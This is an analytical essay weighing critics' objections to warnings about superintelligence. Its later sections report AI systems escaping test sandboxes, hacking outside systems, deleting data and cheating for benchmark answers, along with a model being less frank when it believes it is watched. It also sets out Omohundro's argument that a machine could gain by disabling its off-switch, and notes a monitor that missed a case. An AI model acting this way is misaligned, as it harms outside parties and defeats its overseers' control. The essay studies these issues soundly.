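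Yudkowsky's followers recognised Wiener as a predecessor. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, notes that parts of Wiener's article closely match the forum's discussions of AI risk.

### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

In his paper on the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good advised readers to take science fiction seriously. That is reasonable if it means using science fiction as a source of ideas. In a 2007 blog post, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky criticized using it as evidence. He had noticed that people discussing AI cited *The Matrix* or *The Terminator* as if these films were historical cases. Screenwriters invented the events in them, so the films are not evidence of how often such things happen.

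Yudkowsky thought that films also mislead people in less obvious ways. A storyteller has to settle every detail, including those an honest forecaster would often admit not knowing, and each added detail makes the whole story less probable. People with a film in mind argue about whether the future will be like it and forget the many futures that nobody has filmed. This applies to comforting stories too. Isaac Asimov's robots obey laws that forbid them to harm people, but that is no reason to expect real robots to obey such laws.

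Yudkowsky, who is one of the most prominent people warning about AI, thus made much the same complaint as the critics nineteen years before Ball's essays. He has not entirely followed his own advice. The middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a long fictional story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers and brings about the end of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as only one way things could go, but if the 2007 post is right, the story's details will make many readers more confident than they should be.

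Fiction can also influence researchers without their citing it. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that science fiction gives certain concepts, valid or not, a special standing among computer scientists, and makes young readers want to build what they have read about. This may well help explain why superintelligence gets so much attention. But to undermine a particular warning, a critic has to find a premise that depends on the fiction, and Wiener's war game has no such premise.

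### The argument from failed prophecies

Shermer's second argument is about the record of such predictions. His 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, argues that AI doom scenarios need a long chain of "ifs", any of which could fail, and that AI was developing slowly enough to leave time for safeguards. It also objects that the scenarios treat artificial minds like natural ones and assume that computers will want things. He then cites the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" and concludes that we have plenty of time. In Skeptic in 2024, he called it a fact of history that technologies never lead to utopian or dystopian societies.

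The record is certainly bad. Thelot counts more than 200 entries, most of them religious, on Wikipedia's list of dates that people have predicted for the end of the world. But a run of failures does not make the chance of the next success zero. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is

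(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After 200 failed predictions of the end of the world, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5 percent. The rule assumes that all the predictions are alike and that, before we looked at the record, we thought every underlying rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. It would give Shermer's zero only if the record were infinitely long. A 0.5 percent risk is not small when everybody's life is at stake, because with about eight billion people alive, it amounts to 40 million expected deaths.

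One problem with the calculation is that if any of the 200 predictions had come true, nobody would be left to count them. Anyone who counts will find zero, whether the true rate is one in a million or one in ten, so the count doesn't seem to help us tell these rates apart.

Philosophers disagree about how much this problem weakens the evidence from our survival. John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. He could not have observed any other outcome, but he would be right to suspect that they never meant to hit him. Similarly, if each prophecy had had a one-in-ten chance of coming true, the odds of surviving all 200 would have been less than one in a billion. Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that our survival is ordinary evidence of low risk. In any case, the problem applies only to predictions of total extinction,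 since plenty of people would have survived to write about the famines that Ehrlich predicted.

The answer also changes with the cases we choose to count. Here is what Laplace's rule gives for three different groups:

| Cases counted | Record | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions of the end of the world | 0 of 200 came true | 0.5% |
| Popular fears, before AI, that a technology would destroy civilisation | 0 of 8 came true | 10% |
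| Other human species alive in the last 100,000 years | 4 of 4 died out | 83% |

The eight fears in the second row come from Palladium's history of the subject: aerial bombing, nuclear explosions, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. The result happens to match Hinton's 10 percent, but it is higher than 0.5 percent only because the list is short. Some of the fears are also doubtful examples of failed predictions. For instance, nobody has fought the nuclear war that would test the theory of nuclear winter.

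The third row reflects what Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, calls the gorilla problem. Gorillas and humans share almost 98 percent of their genes, but humans became far more intelligent, and gorillas now depend on us for their survival. Neanderthals, Denisovans and two small-bodied species from Indonesia and the Philippines, all closer relatives of ours, have disappeared, although researchers dispute how much our ancestors had to do with it. This comparison repeats Butler's analogy and its weaknesses, because AI systems did not evolve in competition with us. We cannot use Laplace's rule to decide which row AI belongs in, so we have to examine AI itself.

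An article in UnHerd (2026), published two days after Coxon resigned, listed earthquakes, famines, plagues, nuclear bombs and ice ages that humanity had survived. It argued that even a superintelligence was unlikely to do more damage. But a superintelligence, unlike an ice age, might look for ways around our defences.

It can be hard to say which predictions failed. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, the technology analyst James Lewis lists among the failed panics a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, because he says Covid-19 killed seven million. That is roughly the number of confirmed deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in the first two years. A person who warned of a terrible pandemic in 2019 does not look foolish. Lewis also accepts that one of the great fears, nuclear war, posed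 a real existential threat.

Critics can avoid most of these difficulties by using the record to judge the people who make predictions rather than to estimate the chance that the world will end. Many of those people were sincere, and some gave up a great deal. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, a group of mostly wealthy women who believed that the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford, England, and that Jesus would return there. They bought houses nearby and left their estates to the Society. Its last member, Ruth Kline, died in 2012 after waiting for most of her life. When Coxon says that his colleagues "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, the right response is that people have earnestly believed such things before. This response largely survives the objection that we could only have lived to see failed predictions, because we can often see why they failed. New varieties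 of wheat, for example, helped prevent the famines Ehrlich predicted.

This record is a good reason not to take anybody's word for it, but it counts against some warnings more than others. To move from a probability of 0.5 percent to Hinton's 10 percent, a person needs evidence that is about 22 times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. To reach Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent, they need evidence that is about 40,000 times as likely. The record barely counts against Wiener's argument, because he did not ask readers to trust him.

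This criticism is strongest against predictions of when disaster will come. Palladium argues that popular predictions of technological doom usually go wrong by moving from showing that a disaster is possible to saying that it will happen soon. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. The war came seven years later and killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War had killed with pikes and muskets. Baldwin was right that bombers would burn the cities, but wrong that nobody would rebuild them.

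## Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

Ball's second premise is that the central idea is confused. If "superintelligence" has no clear meaning, nobody can sensibly say how likely it is, so this premise would weaken the warnings more than any list of failed prophecies. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, makes the strongest scholarly case for it. His paper *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI an unscientific myth.

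The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) introduces an earlier version of the argument and lists three fallacies that Mueller finds in predictions of doom. These are the beliefs that a machine could have a general intelligence like ours, that it would have human-like goals and a wish to survive, and that superior intelligence would give it overwhelming power. The claims about generality and power concern what a superintelligence is supposed to be, which is a separate question from whether machines have goals.

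### Where "general" begins

Mueller argues that no definition separates a "general" AI from a "narrow" one. If so, we can't tell whether anybody has built a general system or is about to.

*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about what AGI is. In Science, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) describes how the definition has narrowed. She recalls that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots turned out to be much harder to build than chess programs. Demis Hassabis now defines AGI by cognitive tasks only, and OpenAI's definition covers only "most economically valuable work".

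However, a word can be vague and still useful. Some people are tall, even though no particular height separates them from the rest. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make this reply in their Nature article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and also argue that today's systems are already generally intelligent. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They think we can recognise clear cases without one: people have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't.

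Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous found weak points in this. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do, but then dismiss tasks that need a body as a human-centred standard. Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. His objection matters to whether a machine thinks, but much less to the warnings about superintelligence, because a look-up table that could outmanoeuvre its operators would be just as dangerous as a mind that could.

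Mueller also argues that a machine can teach itself only if it has a fixed measure of success. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, which was possible only because the rules of each game determine who has won. Nobody has written such rules for running a company or negotiating a treaty. This is a real obstacle, and its absence in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly there.

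But a fixed measure need not confine a machine to one task. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives the example of a dog in training, which wants the treat every time but may have to learn many tricks to get it. A fixed measure can also be dangerous if it is a poor substitute for what we want, as with Wiener's war machine, which wins on points and ruins the country. Wiener's argument therefore needs the same premise as Mueller's.

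### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter looked at some 70 definitions of intelligence and concluded that most of them come down to an ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Legg later co-founded DeepMind. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes their definition among the candidates for a universal one. They turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), adding up over every μ in E

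The symbols mean the following:

- **π** is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game of chess. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and so determines what the goal is.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
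- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for most.
- **Υ** (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 3 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.001. An agent that earned half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third would score about 0.19. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, which can only play chess, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. The crude program's score generally rises when they give it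 a longer memory, and again when they let it look two steps ahead.

Treating generality as a matter of degree largely answers Mueller's complaint about definitions, because we can then call one system more general than another without deciding where "narrow" stops. A superintelligence would be a system that scores far above any person, which is a coherent idea.

It is not a very practical one, though. No program can work out K for every environment, so nobody can compute Υ. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says that the original definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The formula also sets no threshold for human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how well a person would score, and suspect it might not be very well, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input. The only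 reference point they offer is the maximum score, which belongs to AIXI, a hypothetical perfect agent that no computer could run.

A deeper problem with the weights is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of language can completely overturn the ranking. They construct a language that gives most of the weight to a world where any departure from a fixed routine ends all future reward. Measured in that language, an agent that mindlessly follows the routine scores close to the maximum, while an AIXI designed for a different language can score close to the minimum. They call the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments of 100 bits or less determine nearly all of an agent's score, although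 almost all environments are more complex than that.

### Smarter in which way?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. In "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", Kelly (2017) argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus in order of intelligence. Mitchell says most cognitive scientists would agree that intelligence is a mixture of general and specialised abilities, mostly suited to a particular way of life, rather than a quantity on a single scale that someone can turn up at will.

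Leike and Hutter's result is a precise version of this point. To combine many abilities into one number, you have to decide how much each ability counts, and different weights give different rankings. Some claims about superintelligence fail for this reason. For example, Mitchell quotes a prediction that AI will become "thousands or millions of times more intelligent than we are", which means nothing without a unit of intelligence.

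But some comparisons don't depend on the weights. CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from a technology policy centre at Princeton, uses the example of center field in baseball, which requires running, throwing and several kinds of hitting. Every major league center fielder is far better than the author at each of these, so they are all better center fielders, however much weight we give to throwing. Similarly, under Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent that does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, gets the higher score whatever the weights are.

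Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does better than another in every computable environment, because some environment always rewards the weaker agent's mistakes. We therefore have to limit the comparison to tasks that matter to people, as the usual definition of superintelligence does with the phrase "nearly every intellectual field". A system could surpass the best people at mathematics, programming, strategy and persuasion without being better than every animal at every task.

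Kelly doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence, because engineering always involves trade-offs and a general-purpose machine can't beat specialised ones at their own jobs. That may be true, but a superintelligence only has to beat people, and evolution did not specialise people for algebra or computer security. A general system can also use specialised tools, just as a mathematician uses a calculator.

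### "Unlimited" and "enough"

Kelly thinks the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover rests on five assumptions that have no evidence behind them. For each, he offers a "heresy" that he considers better supported. The table compares these with the claims an extinction warning depends on.

| The assumption | Kelly's heresy | What the warnings need |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing | Continued progress, at any rate, on the abilities that matter |
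| AI will be general-purpose, like us | People don't have general-purpose minds, and AI won't either | Enough breadth to get round the people trying to stop it |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | The cost of copying human thought in other materials will limit it | Nothing of the kind: an unhuman mind would do |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | Its dimensions are finite | A limit some way above us |
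| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | The ability to resist correction and do great harm |

As CITP points out, Kelly could be right about all five and superintelligence could still exist, since it only has to outperform us. The four-step argument only requires a machine good enough to defeat human correction, just as a chess program can beat a person without playing perfectly. Critics often attack the stronger claim that a machine could be unlimited, which the argument doesn't need.

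A reader commenting on Newport's essay makes the same mistake in a proposed proof that superintelligent machines are impossible. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The reader concludes that a machine will sometimes need human help, and so can't be superintelligent. At most, this rules out a machine that can answer every question, and a machine could outwit the people trying to switch it off without being able to do that.

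One problem with "enough to defeat human correction" is that it depends on the humans. A system that a careful laboratory could easily contain might escape from a careless one. It might also fall short of superintelligence in most fields and be dangerous only because it was very good at breaking into computers. People who warn of extinction rarely say how much ability would be enough against which defences. Critics are right to ask, but the missing detail doesn't make the idea incoherent.

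The warnings do depend on the limit of intelligence being above the human level, and Kelly asks why it couldn't be at our level. That would be a remarkable coincidence. The human brain has to fit through a birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, and a data centre has neither restriction. In mathematics, we already know that the limit is higher. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s.

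Mukunda, however, does not believe in an intelligence explosion. He argues that the more you know, the harder it becomes to learn more. Kelly got a similar answer when he asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more effort, so the levels arrive at a steady pace.

Whether this stops an explosion depends on how much each new level speeds up the research. Suppose each level takes twice as much work as the one before. If each new level makes AI researchers three times as fast, the next one takes only two-thirds as long, and progress accelerates until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits it. If they become only one and a half times as fast, the next level takes a third longer, and progress slows down. Rising difficulty therefore shows that an explosion is not inevitable, but it does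 not by itself refute Good's argument. Slow progress could still take machines past us eventually, but people would have much more time to prepare.

Mitchell also questions self-improvement because an AI may lack easy access to its own software, just as we can't easily re-engineer our own brains. She adds that people have become more capable mainly through tools and institutions, such as schools and libraries. The comparison with brains is weak, because engineers can copy, edit and retrain an AI, and they already use AI to help them do so. Her point about institutions is stronger, but it does not clearly favour the critics, because AI systems learn from our libraries too and many copies of a system can work together.

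### Whether anybody knows how to build one

Cal Newport objects on engineering grounds. On September 9, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport (2026) wrote that Anthropic's staff had admitted to building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction. The next day he explained why he didn't think they could build it. He wrote that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible, and that if they are, we are "many, many key technical innovations" away. He argued that making large language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He regards talk of self-improving AI as a way of avoiding the technical details. In another essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he says he will worry about fences for a Tyrannosaurus once somebody convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs.

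Newport is right that nobody has published a design for a superintelligence. But nobody had a design for most of what current models can do, either, and Rutherford's doubts about atomic energy proved wrong. Newport's forecast also goes beyond what he can know, because if we have no idea how to build such a machine, we can't count the missing innovations. He may be right that there are many, but he needs an argument for this as much as Hubinger needs one for his 10 percent.

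Several of the factual claims that sceptics have relied on are now out of date:

- **Arithmetic.** Critics used to point out that language models made mistakes in sums that any calculator could do. Mukunda writes that only three years passed between OpenAI saying its models were good at grade-school maths and its announcement about Navier-Stokes.
- **Programming.** Newport wrote in his dinosaur essay that the best coding models struggled to produce anything consistently beyond basic demonstrations. By September 2026, Newport was describing agents based on language models as a common technology that millions of software developers use every day "with minimal issues".
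- **Specialisation.** Kelly expected hundreds of new kinds of machine thinking, "none that will be general purpose". The leading language models write essays and computer programs as well as proving theorems. He was partly right, because specialised systems have flourished too. Newport notes that the systems that drive cars and predict the shapes of proteins have little to do with language models.

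None of this proves that superintelligence is close. Mueller's objection is weakest in fields like mathematics. A machine could be the best mathematician in the world and still be bad at running a business, where success takes years to judge. But the errors show that critics should be careful about resting their case on what AI can't do this year. Mitchell's history of AI gives both sides reason for caution. Some scholars she mentions thought that only a machine with general human-level intelligence could beat people at chess or hold a conversation, and they were wrong.

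### What intelligence can do in the physical world

Mueller calls the remaining mistake a belief in omnipotence, the idea that enough intelligence would give a machine unlimited physical power. Kelly calls the same belief "thinkism". He says thinking alone won't reveal how cells age, because somebody has to do the experiments, and cells grow at their own speed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave things out.

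This is a good argument against expecting a superintelligence to cure cancer or invent a doomsday weapon in an afternoon. A machine faces other limits too. It needs electricity and chips, which cost money, and people own the data centres that house the chips. A system that needs huge amounts of data to learn is also limited wherever those data don't exist yet.

However, a machine doesn't need unlimited power to do serious damage. Dictators are no stronger than other people, and they get what they want through others. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would have at least three ways to act on the world:

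- **Copies.** A trained model is a file, so anyone with the file and enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. The copies still need computers, and the owners of those computers may notice.
- **Software.** OpenAI's models needed no body to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Newport takes that attack as a sign of the harm to expect, which he describes as "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". But banks, hospitals and power grids run on software as well.
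- **Hired people.** In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. A human tester had to carry out the steps for it, so this was far from an independent scheme, but people will do physical work for a client they never meet.

The need for experiments also limits some dangers more than others. Inventing a new weapon may take years of testing, but using an existing one or breaking into a system with known flaws takes much less testing. Delay helps people only if they notice something is wrong and can agree to act on it.

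Physical limits are a stronger objection to sudden extinction than to other outcomes. If an AI killed everybody who runs the power stations and makes the chips, it would soon stop working, unless it already had robots that could do their jobs. Samuel Butler thought that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us. But the extinction warnings also cover a permanent loss of control, which could happen with people still alive and running the power stations.

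## Whether it is a mistake to speak of an AI's goals

Butler's hope that machines would treat us kindly because they needed us assumes that a machine can need something and act on that need. Most of the warnings assume this too. Critics call this assumption anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that don't have them.

Mueller's version of the charge is about engineering. He accepts that training can leave a gap between what developers wanted and what they got, but he regards such gaps as ordinary errors, which people notice and correct. In a well-known case that fits his description, OpenAI trained a program in 2016 to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. It scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while its boat caught fire and never finished the race. The researchers could see that they had rewarded the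 wrong thing, and they could explain the behavior without supposing that the program disliked racing.

In Jacobin, Richard Seymour argues that a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat or a motion detector. He describes it as a fixed mathematical function that runs when somebody uses it, with no inner life and no active existence over time. He accepts that researchers may talk about its goals as shorthand, because this is a quick way to predict what it will do. But he objects when people treat the goal as a real cause inside the machine, one that can produce further goals such as staying switched on. He thinks that warnings in Bostrom's tradition depend on this mistake.

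### The intentional stance

Seymour's shorthand is known as the "intentional stance", a term from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In his 1971 paper *Intentional Systems*, Dennett asked how you could predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. In principle, you could apply the laws of physics to its circuits, or study the program and work out what its instructions would produce. Neither method is practical against a good program. You do better to take the intentional stance and assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position on the board and will choose a sensible move.

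Dennett drew a stronger conclusion from it than Seymour does. He thought if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour in this way, then it has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. He also discussed thermostats, but to argue that no sharp line separates a simple device from a creature with a mind. Many philosophers disagree because they think real desires require consciousness or a particular kind of inner structure.

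Even if Dennett is wrong, the extinction warnings can still hold, because they rely on something closer to a distinction that the psychologist William James made in 1890. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press against a card placed in their way and stay there, whereas Romeo, kept from Juliet by a wall, will climb over it or find another route. A thermostat is like the filings, since it will keep the heating on all night if a window is open but has no way to close the window. The more ways a system has of reaching the same result when something blocks it, the more it resembles Romeo. We can test for this without knowing whether the system feels anything.

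A system of this kind can also produce new goals, in the sense that matters here. Nobody told AlphaZero to protect its queen, but it learned to do so by playing against itself, because a player who loses the queen for nothing usually loses the game. Protecting the queen is a goal that serves the goal of winning, and it came from calculation and practice. The word "goal" summarizes the mechanism that moves the pieces and produces these intermediate steps, though Seymour is right that the word itself doesn't move any pieces.

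He has a better point when he says that the shorthand predicts well "in a range of tested circumstances". It may fail in others, which should worry anybody who studies a chatbot and then forecasts the behaviour of a superintelligence. It should also worry anybody who trusts the chatbot, because if "it wants to win" is only a summary of past behaviour, then "it wants to help" is too.

Seymour's remark about existence over time was truer a few years ago. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) explains that the chatbots of early 2024 did no computing between turns of a conversation. When one of them produced the words "I often think about human history", it could not have been describing anything like a person's continuous thinking. The paper adds that this was true of the products of the time but is not a limit in principle.

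Companies now run models as agents, in a loop that can last for hours. The model proposes an action, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model with a record of the work so far. The function stays fixed, as Seymour says, but the record keeps changing, which lets the model continue the task from one step to the next.

### Why a machine might resist shutdown

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro began his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* with a robot whose only aim is to play good chess. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom later developed the argument in more general terms, and neither man assumes that the robot is afraid of dying.

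A small calculation shows why fear isn't necessary. Suppose a machine ranks its options only by how likely they are to get a task done. If it keeps running, it has a 90 percent chance of success, but there is a 30 percent chance that its operators will switch it off before it can finish. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is

0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

If the machine disables the switch, the chance goes back up to 0.9. Disabling the switch is therefore the better option unless it reduces the chance of success by more than 0.27, perhaps because the operators would notice and step in. The calculation doesn't depend on the task, so the answer is the same for playing chess, making paperclips and curing a disease. Money and computing power also improve the odds of finishing most tasks, so the machine has a similar reason to collect them.

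The obvious fix is to count obeying a shutdown order as a success. Leaving the switch alone then scores 0.63 + 0.3 = 0.93, which is better than 0.9. But a machine that could provoke its operators into switching it off would score 1, so the scoring would reward misbehavior. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues worked on this problem in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, but did not find a fully satisfactory solution.

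The argument makes some large assumptions. It assumes that the machine can compare long-term results, foresee the shutdown and find some way to prevent it, and that its aim leaves out most of what its makers care about. Engineers don't choose aims at random, so we can't infer how often training produces a troublesome aim from the fact that *almost any* aim would lead to trouble. A system with a short task and a strong habit of stopping on request might never behave as if it had reasoned this way. Omohundro himself said only that these tendencies would appear unless designers counteracted them.

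A critic could accept all of this as reasoning about an imaginary machine and still disagree about what happens when people try to correct a real one. Mueller expects them to find the error and fix it. Omohundro's argument implies that a capable enough system would treat the people fixing it as one more obstacle. Whether it gets round them depends on how persistent and able it is. It doesn't need an inner life to do this, just as a heat-seeking missile doesn't need to hate the pilot to follow a turning aircraft.

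### The tests that reached real systems

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began as an OpenAI test of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one. The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in breaking into software through known flaws. Scientific American reports that OpenAI had loosened its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agent found an unexpected way out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's hidden answers.

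Melanie Mitchell blames people for failing to secure the test. Ball quotes her conclusion that "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place." Newport also blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness". He saw no "rogue" agent and no surprising new ability, because ExploitGym systems are meant to get round restrictions and break into servers. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought the agents had hardly needed to break in in several cases. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that he told CNBC "the front door was left open".

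Ball also reports a complaint about language from Brigitte Nerlich, a linguist at Nottingham University. An independent report on the break-in, commissioned by OpenAI, called the AI agents "coordinators" and "recruiters" and their work "R&D projects". Nerlich pointed out that the report did not describe the company in similar terms, as an investigator with norms and ethics of its own. This is the most practical form of the anthropomorphism charge, because a reader who pictures a team of scheming machines may forget to ask which people were supposed to be watching them.

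Mitchell's account explains how the break-in was possible, but not why the model cheated on a test by using a route nobody had pointed out to it. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, says in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that AI models will pursue an assigned goal by any means available unless their developers have explicitly trained them not to. This explanation doesn't attribute any wishes to the model, and it is compatible with everything Mitchell says about security. It also describes the kind of persistence that worries people like Omohundro.

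The case is a problem for Mueller's view that people notice errors and correct them. By Mitchell's own account, the operators weren't paying attention. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* notes that Hugging Face reported the attack on July 16, and that OpenAI seems to have realised only several days later that its own AI was responsible. But nobody tried to switch the model off, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have resisted.

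OpenAI's disclosure came on July 21. Nine days later, Anthropic published the results of a search through its own records in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had found three cases in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations. In August it found a fourth, in records that the first search had missed. It then searched far more widely and found no others as serious. In September it published a long assessment of the models' behaviour.

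All four cases began as security exercises in which the model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Mostly wrote that they were part of a simulation |
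| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional one, copying user data and deleting records | Accepted that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Decided it was using a copy of the whole internet, then recognised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

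In July, Anthropic had described the first three cases as closer to operational failures. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, so they appeared to have attacked real targets by mistake. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in its September assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude *said* it believed. This is close to Seymour's point. A model's statement about its beliefs is output, and researchers need other evidence before they treat the stated belief as the cause of what the model did.

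Anthropic's researchers got some of that evidence by restarting the Mythos 5 run from various points, changing the model's input and recording what it did next. They also showed each piece of evidence from the run, by itself, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79 percent of them as signs of a real system, though during the run the model had clearly said so in only about 1 percent of its actions.

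When the researchers added signs that the situation was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of runs. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that it was dealing with the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the upload.

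This looks more like Romeo than like iron filings. At one stage, the model needed a phone number to register an account, so it tried to get money to pay for the number. Nobody had told it to seek money. It did so as a step towards something else, which is a very small example of Omohundro's point about resources.

Other results fit his argument badly. When the researchers added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped immediately 90 percent of the time. A reminder of the rules would not have stopped Omohundro's chess robot. However, when the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped only 40 percent of the time, so its own recent activity seems to have outweighed the instruction.

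Anthropic blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between agents and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. In some cases the models tried to stop the task.

Anthropic was investigating its own product, and readers may want to wait for someone else to confirm its conclusions. It has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation. In one less reassuring result, Mythos 5 acknowledged some possible harm 13 percent of the time when the researchers asked about it partway through the run, and 27 percent of the time when they told it that the operators would not read the answer. Anthropic says the effect isn't large,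 but the difference suggests the model is less frank when writing for its overseers.

Mitchell and Anthropic disagree less than it might seem. Anthropic says that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, but it also thinks a model should behave well when other protections fail, because at some point they will. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that supports this view. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. This time the access was deliberate, but the testers had again chosen to run the model without its usual safeguards.

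Mueller could fairly point out that people are now correcting the error. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80 percent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. Correction has worked so far, but it has been slow, and the systems were not trying to avoid it. Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January, its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this serious, and it never identified a single root cause. One of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

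### Whether the models learned it from stories

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including *R.U.R.*, the *Terminator* scripts and many years of online discussion about machines that deceive their makers. Perhaps a model that misbehaves is only continuing a familiar story. If so, the observed misbehaviour that worries so many people would be a repetition of the old myth.

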